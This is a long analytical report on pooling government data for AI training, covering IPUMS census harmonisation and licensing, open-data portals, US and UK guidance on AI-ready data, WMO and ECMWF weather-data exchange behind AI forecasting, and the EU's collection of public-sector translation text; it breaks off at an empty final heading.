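Each country's census has its own questions and codes, and IPUMS staff translate them into common ones. The employment codes, which the World Bank reproduces in its data catalogue, have three digits. For example, 110 means "at work", 120 means that a person has a job but was not at work in the reference period, and 200 means "unemployed, not specified". According to the World Bank, the first digit (employed, unemployed or inactive) is fully comparable, while the second and third keep details that only some censuses recorded. Researchers can therefore compare all countries on the first digit and still use the finer detail where it exists.

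IPUMS International's *Activity status (employment status)* includes a short program that uses answers to several questions in Brazil's 2000 census to assign the employment status codes 110, 120 or 200. Because the program is public, anyone can check or change its coding decisions.

Austria shows why the extra digits are useful. IPUMS International's documentation for *EEMPSTAT*, a European version of the employment variable, explains that Austria's 1991 census treated people who worked fewer than 12 hours a week as inactive, while the 2001 census counted anyone who worked at least one hour as employed. Someone who worked eight hours a week in both years would seem to have found a job. IPUMS puts these people in a subcategory of the employed, "marginally employed", so researchers can move them out to compare 2001 with earlier years. A developer who kept only the first digit would see a rise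 in Austrian employment that came partly from the change in rules.

Recoding can't recover information that a census never collected. Slovenia's census counted people as unemployed if they had registered with the employment service, and Switzerland's if they were actively seeking work. Ukraine's 2001 census asked only about a person's main source of livelihood, so IPUMS codes people as unemployed if they named unemployment benefits. This leaves out a Ukrainian who was looking for work while living on a relative's wages. IPUMS puts all three groups in the same harmonised category, so calling it "fully comparable" is too generous. Age limits also differ. Greece's data for 1971 to 2001 cover people aged ten and over, while Britain's 2001 data cover ages 16 to 74.

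The documentation describes all these exceptions in prose, so a training program that reads only the codes will miss them. To avoid this, the pool's builders have to turn the notes into data, for instance by adding a column that marks how each census defined unemployment.

#### Protecting the people in the records

IPUMS distributes samples of censuses, such as 5% of the records from four Swiss censuses between 1970 and 2000. Sampling gives some protection by itself, because nobody can be sure that a particular neighbour is in the file. IPUMS International's *Confidentiality* describes the further steps:

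- Names and detailed geographical information come out.
- An undisclosed fraction of records moves from one administrative district to another.
- Households within a district appear in random order.
- Very small groups, such as tiny ethnic categories, merge into larger ones.
- Extreme values, such as very high incomes, get an upper or lower limit.

Each step also reduces what a model can learn. Swapped records weaken local patterns, and a model can't learn about an ethnic group recorded only as "other". IPUMS reports that public-use census records had gone almost four decades without a verified breach of confidentiality. This is reassuring, although it covers only breaches that somebody detected and proved.

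#### What users may do, and whether they may train AI

Every IPUMS International user applies individually and states the purpose of the project. IPUMS International allows only scholarly research and education and bans commercial use, redistribution, genealogy and any attempt to identify a person. Users who can't keep the data secure after a project must destroy it. According to IPUMS, agreements for all its collections last one year and can be renewed. Agreements for the international collection also bind the user's institution. A violation can lead to recall of the data, professional censure, dismissal or a lawsuit.

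These terms don't mention AI, so whether they allow someone to train a model depends on the model's purpose and who gets it. A sociologist who trains a model on the records to study migration, and keeps the model and the records on a secure university computer, probably complies. When Askey, a user of IPUMS's online forum, asked about building an AI to read old American census records, the reply was that analysis with a local AI or language model is appropriate if it respects the rest of the licence. That reply concerned the American collection, whose rules are looser in places.

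Sending the records to a commercial chatbot is much more doubtful, because the terms ban redistribution. Two other data providers explicitly restrict this. ICPSR (2024), a social science data archive at the University of Michigan, permits language models only if they meet conditions on keeping users' data or run inside a secure network. NSHAP's *AI Policy Statement* (2026), which applies to users of an American survey of older people, treats uploading data to a public AI platform as redistribution and forbids it.

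A public-interest model is harder to fit within the IPUMS terms than the sociologist's. If a ministry uses it to plan services, that is neither scholarly research nor education. If anyone may use the model, some will use it commercially. Published weights might also count as redistribution if people can extract census records from them. The developer would need written approval from every statistical office whose records it used, which is the sort of work the common agreement was meant to save. IPUMS could add a clause on AI training to its agreement and let each office accept or refuse it. Some would surely refuse, because they promised respondents that their answers would be used for statistics.

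### Open-data portals

Governments took almost the opposite approach with open-data portals, releasing large numbers of files to everyone without first agreeing on what the contents meant. The United States opened data.gov in May 2009 with 47 datasets, and by early 2025 it listed about 300,000, including earthquake records and farm prices. Britain followed with data.gov.uk in 2010. At their June 2013 summit, G8 leaders signed an Open Data Charter, promising to release data openly by default and to publish national action plans. The charter set no penalties, and governments carried it out very unevenly.

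The EU's portal, data.europa.eu, covers the most countries. It collects descriptions of datasets from national portals and lists well over a million of them, but the files stay with the bodies that published them. Since June 2024, EU law has also required member states to release certain "high-value" datasets, including weather observations, maps and statistics, for free and in machine-readable form.

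The World Wide Web Foundation reported in 2017 that only 7% of the 1,725 government datasets it surveyed across 115 countries were fully open, meaning free, machine-readable and under an open licence, among other conditions. The EU portal scores each dataset's description out of 405 points, on criteria such as working download links and a stated licence. This score is useful, but a dataset can get full marks even if its unemployment column follows a definition that no other country uses.

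Use is harder to measure, since a download doesn't show whether anyone did anything with the file. Britain's National Audit Office found in 2012 that more than four-fifths of visitors to data.gov.uk left from the home page or the main data page. Many datasets were never meant for heavy use. The Open Data Institute told the British government that departments publish many datasets for transparency, so these datasets lack versions developers can track and interfaces software can query.

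To turn a list of files into a training set, a developer has to find the right files, check each licence, convert the formats, match place names and dates, and remove duplicates and outdated versions. Most of this is tedious but possible, and AI agents can now do much of it. Working out what the data mean is harder. Portals describe datasets with a standard called DCAT, which covers the title, publisher, date and similar facts. It doesn't describe individual columns and can only point to a separate data dictionary, if there is one. A developer who searches for "unemployment" will therefore find registered counts and survey estimates under the same heading.

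IPUMS harmonised more than 700 variables, all for one kind of data, by having specialists read each country's questionnaire. Nobody does this work for the hundreds of thousands of files on a portal. But anyone can use a portal's files today, while the conditions on IPUMS data rule out most public AI services. Official statistics are seldom both open and comparable in the detail that training needs.

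### Guidelines for AI-ready data

Some governments have tried to improve their data files. The US Department of Commerce, which includes the Census Bureau, the patent office and the national weather and ocean agency, publishes over 150,000 datasets. Its *Generative Artificial Intelligence and Open Data* (2025) aims to get AI systems to report the department's data accurately and use it over less reliable sources. It sets out ten guidelines containing 32 recommended practices.

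| Topic | Guideline | What publishers should do |
|---|---|---|
| Documentation | Give context | State intended uses, limits, biases and origin; use permanent identifiers; update the notes with each release; publish the processing code |
| Documentation | Make it accessible | Write for people and for machines; prefer open-source software |
| Formats | Structure data and metadata | Describe the dataset and every column; follow common schemas; mark missing values and name files consistently |
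| Formats | Make them available | Use machine-readable, open formats with a clear structure; offer raw and processed versions |
| Storage | Use consistent formats | Compress large files in open formats; include the long written documentation |
| Storage | Make retrieval easy | Offer an interface for software and a direct download; keep websites current and easy to crawl |
| Licensing | Make permissions clear | Publish machine-readable terms and rights information; tell crawlers what they may collect; separate data licences from copyright licences |
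| Licensing | Write terms together | Draft them jointly and use the same wording across the department |
| Quality | Prepare for retrieval | Show quality in the metadata; automate checks; adapt software interfaces |
| Quality | Keep evaluating | Build benchmarks; guide AI answers about the data; work with AI developers so that official data comes first |

The most useful practice for a data pool is to describe every column. The Commerce Department recommends stating what a column measures and how precise it is, and suggests linking values to outside vocabularies. If two countries linked their unemployment columns to the definitions they use, software could detect any difference between them before training. The department also recommends marking missing information as unknown instead of leaving it out, because unmarked gaps are easy to overlook.

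The Commerce Department does not recommend that AI systems give statistics directly from their training data, because language models produce answers by probability. It prefers fine-tuning and retrieval, to keep figures accurate and current. Of the two, only retrieval reflects the change when a statistical office revises a figure.

The UK government's *Guidelines and best practices for making government datasets ready for AI* (2026) came a year later. It has four pillars, taken from the Open Data Institute, and ten principles.

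| Pillar | Principle | What departments should do |
|---|---|---|
| Technical | Level of detail | Keep raw, cleaned and summarised versions, and record which suits which use |
| Technical | Variety | Handle text, images and maps; prepare text for search by meaning; offer standard connections such as MCP |
| Technical | Scale and speed | Put computing close to the data; move rarely used data to cheaper storage |
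| Quality | Data quality | Run an action plan with named owners; watch for errors and gradual changes; trace data to its source |
| Quality | Data as a product | Give each dataset an owner, a catalogue entry and a promised level of service |
| Quality | Context | Record why the department collected the data and which rules and decisions shaped it |
| Organisation | Governance | Assign responsibility for access, quality and incidents; publish changes |
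| Organisation | Sharing | Agree on common standards and limit access to stated purposes |
| Organisation | Skills | Provide glossaries, training and experts who know the data |
| Legal and ethical | Security and compliance | Encrypt data and log access; document the legal basis; assess privacy risks; publish known biases and acceptable uses |

A checklist follows, with questions such as whether the team knows if it may use the data for training and whether it could reconstruct a training set exactly. The UK government admits that no universal checklist can determine whether a dataset is ready, because readiness depends on the use.

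According to the UK government, summarised data is generally unsuitable for training AI models, because summarising removes the variation that a model learns from. But most of what statistical offices can publish is summarised. Protecting people's privacy therefore makes a portal's data less useful for training. One way around this is remote access, where approved users work on records inside the holder's own system.

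The American and British governments both found that their own data was far from ready for AI. The US Commerce Department's bureaus used inconsistent formats, documentation and licences. In Britain, the National Health Service reported more than 50 systems for managing contacts and 190 for authorisation, and the environment department had over 500 services that used paper forms. One team spent more than a year aligning privacy notices across departments before it could analyse public consultations with AI. The British evidence comes mainly from seven interviews and a review of 12 organisations, so it shows which problems occur but not how common they are.

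Neither set of guidelines is binding or comes with deadlines or penalties. Both are also national in scope. The British section on sharing covers only departments, and the American one on joint terms covers only bureaus of the same ministry. Most of the recommendations would still help a foreign user, particularly those on columns and context. But a country could follow all of them, publish a well-documented registered unemployment rate, and still have a figure that a developer shouldn't put in the same column as its neighbour's.

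## Reciprocal exchange: weather data and AI forecasting

In a data pool, reciprocity means that members contribute because the others do and because each expects to gain from the pooled data. The contributions need not be equal. A small weather service may send readings from a dozen stations and a large one may send data from several satellites, and both receive global forecasts in return.

The World Meteorological Organization (WMO), the UN agency for weather, climate and water, coordinates a reciprocal exchange of weather data among 193 states and territories. National weather services send observations every day, often within minutes. Forecasting centres feed these into their models, and the national services rely on the output for their own forecasts, according to WMO. The exchange is decades older than AI forecasting and has produced the most complete pool of government data yet used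 to train AI models.

### Core and recommended data

In October 2021 WMO's members adopted a single policy for all the data they exchange, replacing separate resolutions on weather, water and climate. The policy divides the data into two tiers (WMO, 2021). Core data is what countries need to protect life and property, while recommended data supports forecasting and monitoring beyond that minimum.

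| | Core data | Recommended data |
|---|---|---|
| Duty | Members "shall" share it | Members "should" share it |
| Conditions on use | None, though owners may ask for credit | Allowed, for example through a licence |
| Price | At most the cost of copying and delivery | Free for public research and education; owners may charge others |
| Weather | Readings from a basic global network of stations; agreed satellite data; forecasts from designated centres | Other readings from regional networks |
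| Climate | Reanalyses; long records from reference stations | Members' other climate data |
| Rivers and lakes | Readings from reference stations; agreed satellite data | Most other station readings |

WMO calls core data "free and unrestricted", which means that anyone, including companies, may use, reuse and share it without charge or conditions.

The duty to share data is softer than the word "shall" suggests. In the preamble, WMO's members acknowledge that a government that has done its utmost to carry out the organisation's decisions may still choose, under its own laws, how much data to release. In the same sentence they warn that "without reciprocity, international data exchange cannot be sustained", but this is not a rule, and no clause lets members cut off a country that withholds its readings. Cutting it off would deprive its people of storm warnings without giving anyone else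 more data.

WMO relies on monitoring and imposes no fines. Its Executive Council oversees compliance, its Secretary-General has to report on each member's progress using set indicators, and the heads of its regional associations monitor their own regions. Compliance is at least easier to check than it is for most international promises, because it is clear whether a station's readings have arrived.

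Some countries share little data because they have few working weather stations. The Systematic Observations Financing Facility (SOFF), a fund set up by WMO, the UN Environment Programme and other partners, helps poorer countries build and maintain stations. According to ECMWF's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), countries in Africa and the Caribbean that receive this support now share additional observations, which ECMWF feeds into its forecasting systems. In turn, users in Tanzania, Bangladesh and the Caribbean use ECMWF's real-time data.

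### From observations to an AI forecast

ECMWF collects about 800 million observations a day. Its physics-based forecasting system uses about 60 million of them, partly because neighbouring satellite readings largely repeat each other.

Data assimilation combines the observations with a short forecast from the previous run. Suppose the forecast for a village is 14°C, with a typical error of 1 degree, and a thermometer there reads 16°C, with a typical error of 0.5 degrees. The best estimate weights each figure by one divided by its squared error, so the thermometer counts four times as much as the forecast:

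(1 × 14 + 4 × 16) / 5 = 15.6°C

The real system does this for millions of values at once, and a correction at the village also changes the estimates for the next valley and for the wind above it. The result, called an analysis, is a complete map of the atmosphere, including places where nobody took measurements.

Assimilation also does much of the harmonising that IPUMS staff do by hand for censuses. A thermometer measures temperature and a satellite measures radiation, so their readings can't be combined directly. For each instrument, the system calculates the reading it should give if the forecast were right, then uses the difference from the actual reading to correct the forecast. It can also estimate and remove some instruments' consistent errors.

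ECMWF's daily analyses from past years are a poor training set by themselves, because upgrades to the system caused jumps in the data. A reanalysis avoids most of these jumps by running one fixed version of the system over the historical observations. ERA5 is ECMWF's reanalysis for Copernicus, the EU's Earth observation programme. It isn't perfectly uniform either, because it starts in 1940, before satellites, and its early decades depend more on the physics in the forecasting system. AI developers usually begin their training data in 1979, when satellite coverage became much better. Even after that, the data come partly from measurements and partly from an older, physics-based model that filled in the gaps.

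Developers turn ERA5 into training examples by pairing the state of the atmosphere at one moment with its state six hours later. *Introducing the Anemoi training-ready version of ERA5* (Chantry, Buontempo and Raoult, 2025) describes a free copy prepared for this purpose. The copy covers 1979 to 2023 on a grid with points about one degree apart. Each grid point has 101 values: six variables at 13 levels of the atmosphere, and 23 others such as rainfall and wind near the surface. There are about 65,700 snapshots, one every six hours for 45 years. The data takes up about half a terabyte, which is small enough for a university group to download.

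AIFS, which also began its training on ERA5, has run operationally as a single forecast since February 2025 and also as an ensemble of 51 forecasts since July 2025. Each run starts from a new analysis, which the physics-based system makes from the latest observations. AIFS therefore depends on the exchange both for the decades of shared records used to train it and for the current readings used to start each run. A government that left the exchange could keep the published weights, but they would be of little use without a current analysis of the world's weather.

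### How good the forecasts are

In ECMWF's evaluation for 2025, its AI forecasting system, AIFS, had smaller errors than its physics-based system on most measures and at almost every forecast range. Errors were typically 5–15% smaller for forecasts several days ahead, and predictions of tropical cyclone tracks were also better. The AIFS ensemble beat physics-based models by up to 20% on many measures, including surface temperature, and uses up to 1,000 times less energy to produce forecasts.

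ECMWF did this comparison itself, although a technical committee reviews the results and both systems are its own. The AIFS ensemble's coarse resolution is a bigger limitation. Its grid spacing is about 31 km, compared with about 9 km for the physics-based ensemble, so many thunderstorms are smaller than a single AIFS grid cell. ECMWF still considers the physics-based system indispensable for fine detail and for interactions between the atmosphere, oceans and land. ECMWF's *Powering the AI weather revolution* describes running the two systems side by side to learn where each is weak.

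These scores compare two methods that use the same pooled data, so they don't measure what pooling adds. The argument for pooling is that weather moves between countries. A storm that reaches Ireland on Friday may be off Newfoundland on Wednesday, far beyond the range of Irish instruments.

### Who runs ECMWF, and who pays for it

WMO's exchange is open to almost every country. ECMWF is much smaller and has firmer rules. Its 23 member states govern it, while its 12 co-operating states contribute money and receive its forecasts but have no vote in its Council.

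Under ECMWF's *Amended Convention Establishing the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts* (2005), every member state has one vote, and a simple majority settles ordinary matters. Setting the budget or deciding who may have ECMWF's products requires the votes of two-thirds of the member states, which together must pay at least two-thirds of the contributions. Admitting a new member requires a unanimous vote.

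Contributions depend on each country's average gross national income over three years. Under the provisional scale attached to the Convention in the 1970s, Germany, France, Britain and Italy were to pay 69% of the total. They were only four of 19 countries, however, so the double majority rule kept them from passing a budget without the smaller ones. Germany and France together were to pay 41%, enough to block a budget.

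Under the Convention, a member state that owes more than its contributions for the current and previous years loses its vote unless the Council makes an exception. A state that leaves must give about two years' notice, keep paying towards commitments already made, and give up its claim on ECMWF's assets. If departures raised the remaining members' contributions by a fifth, ECMWF would dissolve unless the Council voted to continue.

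ECMWF owns everything it produces but gives member states a free licence to use its technology for weather forecasting. They also get access to its supercomputers and training courses, and receive its forecasts in real time. A weather service therefore has much more to lose by leaving ECMWF than by neglecting its duties under the WMO policy.

ECMWF's *Financial Statements of Account 2024* report total operating revenue of £189.2 million. Member and co-operating states contributed £62.7 million, and outside funding, mostly from EU programmes, came to £82.3 million. Sales of forecasts and data brought in £12.6 million, about 7% of the total. The EU therefore pays for a large part of ECMWF's work, including ERA5.

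### Anemoi and the Machine Learning Project

ERA5 is too coarse for a country that wants forecasts for individual valleys. National weather services usually hold the finer records. Anemoi, an open-source framework that ECMWF and several of these services launched in 2024, gives them common tools to prepare this data, train models on it and run the models daily.

Anemoi's catalogue contains more than 150 training datasets, which draw on ERA5, ECMWF's operational data, satellite and ground observations, and member states' archives. Several European supercomputers hold copies, so a weather service can train a model where the data is stored. ECMWF's *Anemoi* (2026) reports that Germany's weather service has used Anemoi to build its own AI forecasting model, AICON, which now runs operationally. Countries can therefore share data and software without sharing one model.

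Software alone wouldn't help a service that has no machine-learning staff. In 2023 ECMWF's Council set aside £8.365 million from the previous year's surplus for four years of machine-learning work, including a joint project with member states. The Norwegian and Swiss weather services lead the resulting Machine Learning Project, which pays national services to take part. Fourteen joined at first, Latvia and Morocco followed in January 2026, and Slovenia is due to start in January 2027, bringing the total to seventeen. Morocco is outside Europe and is not a full member of ECMWF, so the project already extends beyond the states that govern the organisation.

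### Why exchange works for weather

Weather services had several advantages that few other data pools will have. All countries share one atmosphere, so a reading in Iceland can improve a forecast in Poland, and no country can observe everything that affects its own weather. The readings also raise no privacy problems.

A weather service that shares its data also receives a better forecast the same day, while a statistical office that shares census records may wait years for a study it can use. This quick return makes the cost of a weather station much easier to defend to a finance ministry.

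Finally, the institutions already existed, WMO since 1951 and ECMWF since 1975. When AI forecasting became possible, ECMWF already had the archive, the supercomputers, the experts and an agreed way to vote and share costs, so it needed only a few million pounds a year to start. Countries that want to pool court judgments or records of crop diseases would have to pay for most of these things first.

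Rivers allow a partial test of these explanations. River levels are physical measurements with no personal data, yet most readings from river stations are only recommended data. This is likely because the benefits of sharing are less mutual. Water flows one way, so a downstream country gains much from upstream readings and has little to offer in return. An upstream government may also worry that its neighbours will use the readings against it in disputes over dams.

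ECMWF's history is another reason to doubt that data will be shared freely just because it is harmless. Its forecasts never contained personal data, but for decades it sold them under restrictive licences.

### What opening the catalogue did to ECMWF's income

In the 1980s, member states asked ECMWF to start licensing its forecasts so that users would share the cost of producing them. In *From Licensing to Open Access*, Pidduck, Modigliani and colleagues (2026) explain how the system worked and how ECMWF ended it. Customers paid according to the number of variables, the area and the level of detail they wanted, and the licence forbade them to pass the data on. Some customers altered the data slightly to get round this rule, and ECMWF often learned of it from those customers' competitors.

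In December 2019 ECMWF's Council decided to move gradually to open data. Member states broadly supported the aim, but few would promise in advance to pay more if income fell. ECMWF therefore decided each year how much licence income it could afford to lose, cut prices and expanded its free offer to match, and compared the result with its forecast. In July 2024, for example, it reduced its maximum charge for data from €70,000 to €47,500. Every year it lost less income than it had predicted, so it completed the move in October 2025, a year early.

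ECMWF's entire real-time catalogue now has a CC BY 4.0 licence, so users are no longer banned from redistributing the data. ECMWF produces more than 400 terabytes a day and can't send all of it to everyone free, so the free downloads are a selection at lower resolution. The data itself is free, but customers can pay for delivery with options such as round-the-clock support and more control over what they receive, and companies that need very large volumes at fixed times have to pay.

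More than 480 organisations moved to the new system, and fewer than 25 left altogether. Over 93% still had a paid agreement six months later. Some used the money they saved on data charges to buy better service. Monthly downloads from ECMWF's own servers rose from 980 terabytes to a peak of 1,301 in December 2025, and users downloaded even more from Amazon's copy of the data.

This is encouraging but weak evidence about income, because it counts customers rather than revenue. Some customers may have moved to cheaper packages, and six months is too short for most annual contracts to have come up for renewal more than once. Pidduck and colleagues, all six of whom work or have worked for ECMWF, acknowledge these limits. Income from sales had already fallen by 8% in 2024, from £13.7 million to £12.6 million, during the years of price cuts. Even if sales had stopped, states could have replaced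 that income by raising their contributions by a fifth. An institution that depends mainly on sales could not take the same risk.

### Companies that trained on the shared archive

Chantry and colleagues name three well-known company models trained entirely on ERA5: NVIDIA's FourCastNet, Huawei's Pangu-Weather and Google DeepMind's GraphCast. None of these companies runs a national network of weather stations. Critics can fairly call this free-riding, or using what others contribute without contributing oneself. Taxpayers paid for the observations and the archive, which companies can use to build products that compete with public services.

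Google's terms for its real-time experimental forecasts strengthen the complaint. According to Pidduck and colleagues, the terms closely follow ECMWF's old licence, including its distinction between products from which a customer could recover the original data and products from which nobody could. Google thus trained its models on an open archive and restricted its own forecasts in the kind of way that ECMWF was abandoning.

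Defenders of open access reply that copying ERA5 doesn't use it up, and that public weather services benefited from the companies' work with it. Chantry and colleagues say that the early models trained on ERA5 helped to inspire AIFS. One of these came from the researcher Ryan Keisler, not a large company. A licence strict enough to keep out Huawei and Google could easily have kept out people like him and poorer countries' weather services. Some companies also give something back, as Google did when it opened its cyclone model to researchers.

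It would also be awkward for ECMWF to complain too much, because its forecasts depend on observations that countries around the world supply for free. Pidduck and colleagues make this point themselves when they ask whether it's fair for a few dozen states to pay for data that everyone uses.

The reply is convincing about the past but less so about the future. Free AI forecasts could weaken the case for paying those who make the observations. Pidduck and colleagues expect free AI forecasts, including those from AIFS, to put pressure on ECMWF's paid services, although this hasn't yet become a serious problem. Governments might also cut spending on stations and satellites if forecasts seem to come free from technology companies. Such cuts would make those companies' models worse too, since they need current observations, but companies have no duty to fill the gap. The 2021 policy only encourages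 firms to consider sharing data in return where this makes economic sense. Charging large companies for reanalyses would be difficult, because WMO counts reanalyses from its designated centres as core data, which members have agreed to share without conditions.

### WMO's decisions on AI

In October 2025, an extraordinary session of WMO's Congress called on governments, companies and universities to develop AI forecasting together, and supported open data and open-source tools. Members also agreed to bring AI into the worldwide network of centres that supply forecasts to national services, and to draw up a new strategy for the network. They insisted that AI should complement existing forecasting methods and not replace them, partly because it still has trouble with severe local weather.

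The World Meteorological Congress also asked for more help for poorer members, which may find AI forecasting particularly useful because a trained model needs far less computing power than a physics-based one. In a pilot project, Norway's weather service is working with Malawi's on a ready-made AI forecasting package. WMO's *World Meteorological Congress endorses actions to promote AI for forecasts and warnings* (2025) reports that forecasts improved but gives no figures.

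WMO will have to do this work while short of cash. At the same session, members asked for a task force to revise WMO's plans for 2026 and 2027 because of continuing liquidity problems. The Executive Council confirmed a two-year budget of 138.7 million Swiss francs, less than ECMWF's revenue for 2024 alone.

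## Voluntary contribution: public-sector text for translation and language models

Since 2015, the European Commission has tried to collect translated text from national public offices. The offices had no duty to send it and got much less in return than weather services do. The Commission's main effort, the European Language Resource Coordination (ELRC), ran until 2022 and is the best-documented attempt to gather government text by asking for it.

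### eTranslation and the text behind it

eTranslation is the Commission's machine translation service, launched in 2017. Public administrations, small businesses and university language departments can use it free. It translated 19 million pages in its first year and 891 million in 2025, according to the European Commission.

Translation systems learn from parallel text, which is sentences paired with human translations. The EU has plenty of it because a 1958 regulation requires its institutions to issue their laws in every official language. Their translators' work has gone into Euramis, a database the institutions share, since the mid-1990s. Euramis holds about 100 billion tokens in two billion sentences and grows by 400,000 sentences a day, according to *Empowering Europe with Language Data for European AI* (Ellinides, 2026).

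Euramis is large but narrow, and a system trained on directives and regulations may translate a hospital leaflet badly. The Commission wanted eTranslation to handle health, social security, consumer rights and public procurement as well. Much of the text on these subjects was held by national ministries and agencies, and ELRC's job was to collect it.

### How ELRC collected text

The German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence ran ELRC with partners in France, Greece and Latvia. Each participating country had two national contacts, a language technology expert who knew what a translation system could use and a public administration official who knew whom to ask for it. The contacts formed ELRC's oversight board. By 2020, ELRC had held 57 workshops in their countries.

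The most useful thing an office could give was a translation memory, a database in which translation software stores each sentence beside its translation. Glossaries and ordinary bilingual documents were also welcome, but they needed more work. Lösch, Mapelli and colleagues (2021), in *Collection and Curation of Language Data within the European Language Resource Coordination*, describe what ELRC's staff did with raw documents:

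1. They extracted the text from PDF or Word files.
2. Software matched each document with its translation and then paired the sentences.
3. Filters removed bad pairs, such as those with misspelled words or very different lengths.
4. Staff saved the result in a standard format and wrote a report on its quality. For languages with little data, people sometimes checked the sentences by hand.

Staff then checked whether EU rules on reusing public-sector information covered the text, whether copyright protected it and, if so, who owned it. Next, they looked for a public licence or, if there was none, terms of use that settled these questions. For text from websites, they checked the list of addresses by hand and dropped sites that neither the EU rules nor an open licence covered.

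By February 2020, ELRC's repository held more than 1,400 resources, almost 80% of them in two or more languages. According to *Language Data Sharing in European Public Services* (Smal, Lösch and colleagues, 2020), over 80% had permissive licences, so companies and researchers could also use them. About a year later, the repository had almost 2,500 resources and tools, containing more than 200 billion words.

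These totals overstate the response from public offices. Lösch and colleagues put the number of public-sector contributors at just over 60, or about two per country after five years. ELRC also ran its own crawler over the websites of ministries, museums and local authorities, and took in data from other EU-funded projects. The 60 or so contributors are unlikely to have supplied the whole repository, since each would have had to give about 40 resources.

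The size of contributions also varied widely. The table includes three from PRINCIPLE, an EU-funded project that collected text in Croatian, Icelandic, Irish and Norwegian between 2019 and 2021 and published most of it through ELRC. *Sharing high-quality language resources in the legal domain*, by Bago, Castilho and colleagues, gives the project's figures.

| Source | How the text arrived | Sentence pairs |
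|---|---|---|
| Press releases from Cyprus's press office | Contribution | 5,162 |
| A Polish ministry's science news website | Crawling | about 28,000 |
| Legal documents from Croatia's foreign ministry | Contribution | 113,685 |
| VoxEurop, a news site in ten languages | Crawling | 927,707 |
| Translation memory of Iceland's foreign ministry | Contribution | 1,065,736 |
| Translation memory of Norway's foreign ministry | Contribution | about 1.1 million |

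Iceland has fewer than 400,000 people, yet its foreign ministry contributed about 200 times as many sentence pairs as the Cypriot press releases did. Keeping translations in machine-readable form, as the ministry had done, mattered more than the size of the country.

### Why so few offices contributed

ELRC studied the obstacles to sharing in 29 countries. The two national contacts in each country completed one questionnaire together. They answered open questions, such as how the public sector meets its translation needs, and ranked the obstacles. ELRC's staff then drafted a profile of each country, drawing also on what they had heard at the workshops, and the contacts corrected and extended it. ELRC published the results in *Sustainable Language Data Sharing to Support Language Equality in Multilingual Europe* (Berzins, Choukri and colleagues, 2019), which reports six obstacles.

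| Obstacle | Evidence from the 29 countries |
|---|---|
| Offices see little value in language data | 14 countries ranked this first and 10 ranked it second; none ranked it fifth or sixth |
| Nobody is responsible | Only 8 countries had a dedicated budget for language technology; in Hungary nobody below a secretary of state could approve a release |
| Translators lack software or skills | All official translators used translation software in only 2 countries, Germany and Slovenia |
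| Offices manage the data badly | Confidential and public texts often sit in the same translation memory, so the office can share neither |
| Contractors keep the translation memories | 13 countries never asked for them back, 11 had some offices that did, and 5 usually did |
| Offices fear breaking the law | Contracts often leave copyright with the translator; data-protection rules made officials more cautious |

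The ranking is informative, but it comes from national contacts who had agreed to promote data sharing and probably thought that other officials undervalued language data. An official who declined might have given a different reason, such as having no time. The findings on contracts and software are more reliable because they concern what offices did.

Public bodies had paid for much of the missing data. When an office hires an outside translator, it usually receives only the finished document, and the translator keeps the translation memory. A contract can require the translator to deliver both. Some Dutch offices included this clause and then dropped it to get a lower price. In Ireland, more offices asked for translation memories after the local workshops, which suggests that some had never thought to ask.

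Officials in 19 of the 29 countries also used free online translation services, despite the security risk. They therefore passed government text to outside companies while their offices hesitated to share published translations with the Commission.

Berzins and colleagues recommended adding language data to the EU's list of high-value datasets, but the EU did not do so. Contributing text therefore remained voluntary and brought no special reward, because offices could use eTranslation on the same terms whether or not they contributed.

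PRINCIPLE offered contributors more in return. Ministries that supplied text got a translation engine adapted to their own documents, with technical support, for the length of the project. Some of their data was sensitive, so it went only to the Commission to train eTranslation, not to the public repository. The project received two large translation memories from foreign ministries, but they are weak evidence that the offer worked, especially since Norway's ministry had already given ELRC about 733,000 of its sentence pairs. Still, the offer directly addressed the obstacle that most countries ranked highest, by showing each office the value of its text.

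### How much the data improved eTranslation

The European Commission calls ELRC's data "instrumental" in training eTranslation but gives no figure for its effect. Measuring that effect would require comparing translations from the same system trained with and without the data, and the Commission does not appear to have published such a test. Euramis translation memories may have contributed most to the system's quality. *eTranslation's Submissions to the WMT 2019 News Task* (Oravecz, Bontcheva and colleagues, 2019), written by the service's own developers, describes engines trained on them.

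PRINCIPLE provides the nearest evidence. Bago and colleagues first trained general translation engines using only text already in ELRC's repository. They tested the engines on repository sentences held back from training, using BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 that rises as more of the output's word sequences also occur in a human translation. Their English–Irish engine scored 58 and Google Translate 39, and their English–Norwegian engine scored 47 and Google 35. The comparison favours the project's engines because the test sentences came from the same collection as their training data.

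The team then adapted engines to individual ministries and tested them on new legal or administrative text that each ministry had chosen.

| Office (translating from English) | Adapted engine | eTranslation | Google Translate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Croatia's foreign ministry | 28.0 | 25.8 | 21.4 |
| Ireland's translation service for legislation | 73.5 | 72.9 | 47.0 |
| Ireland's justice department | 45.0 | 49.9 | 38.9 |
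| Norway's foreign ministry | 48.4 | 40.8 | 40.3 |
| Iceland's foreign ministry | 35.9 | 23.2 | 23.6 |

A ministry's own text clearly helped in Norway and Iceland. In Ireland, eTranslation did about as well as the adapted engine on legislation and better on the justice department's text. eTranslation had clearly been trained on a good deal of official Irish, but Bago and colleagues couldn't tell whether that text came from ELRC or Euramis, because they had no access to the list of its training data.

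An earlier Norwegian test shows how hard it is to isolate the effect of new data. On one ministry's sentences, an engine adapted to that ministry scored 66.5 and the general engine scored 54.3. But two-thirds of the ministry's translation memory was already in the general engine's training data, so much of the improvement came from concentrating on the ministry's style and vocabulary, not from additional text.

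Higher-scoring engines didn't reliably save time either. At Ireland's legislative translation service, one translator finished faster by correcting the engine's output than by using the usual translation memory (2 hours 29 minutes against 3 hours 22), but another took longer (7 hours 45 against 6 hours 30). A test with two translators is too small to show whether the engines generally save time. The engines date from 2021, before large language models changed machine translation.

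### The Language Data Space

The Commission's next project, the Common European Language Data Space, was less like a pool. It lets companies, public bodies and researchers offer language data to each other. Gelin (2026) describes it as a "platform and marketplace", built under a contract worth €6 million plus a further €2 million. The four organisations that started ELRC are building it, and representatives of member states and an industry user group help govern it.

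ELRC's staff went to ministries, cleaned their files and checked the rights. A marketplace leaves more of this work to whoever offers the data, which suits a publisher with something to sell. A better platform won't fix the problems that many public offices reported to ELRC: they had no responsible person or suitable software, and they didn't know their text was valuable.

The European Commission's *Commission welcomes new initiative to support European cultural and linguistic diversity* (2025) announced the launch of the Language Data Space in March 2025, together with the Alliance for Language Technologies, a consortium of member states. The software is still in development. Piperidis, Labropoulou and colleagues described it as a beta version in *Common European Language Data Space* in May 2026, and the European Commission (2026) announced version 4.0.0 for early September.

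### A language model trained on Euramis

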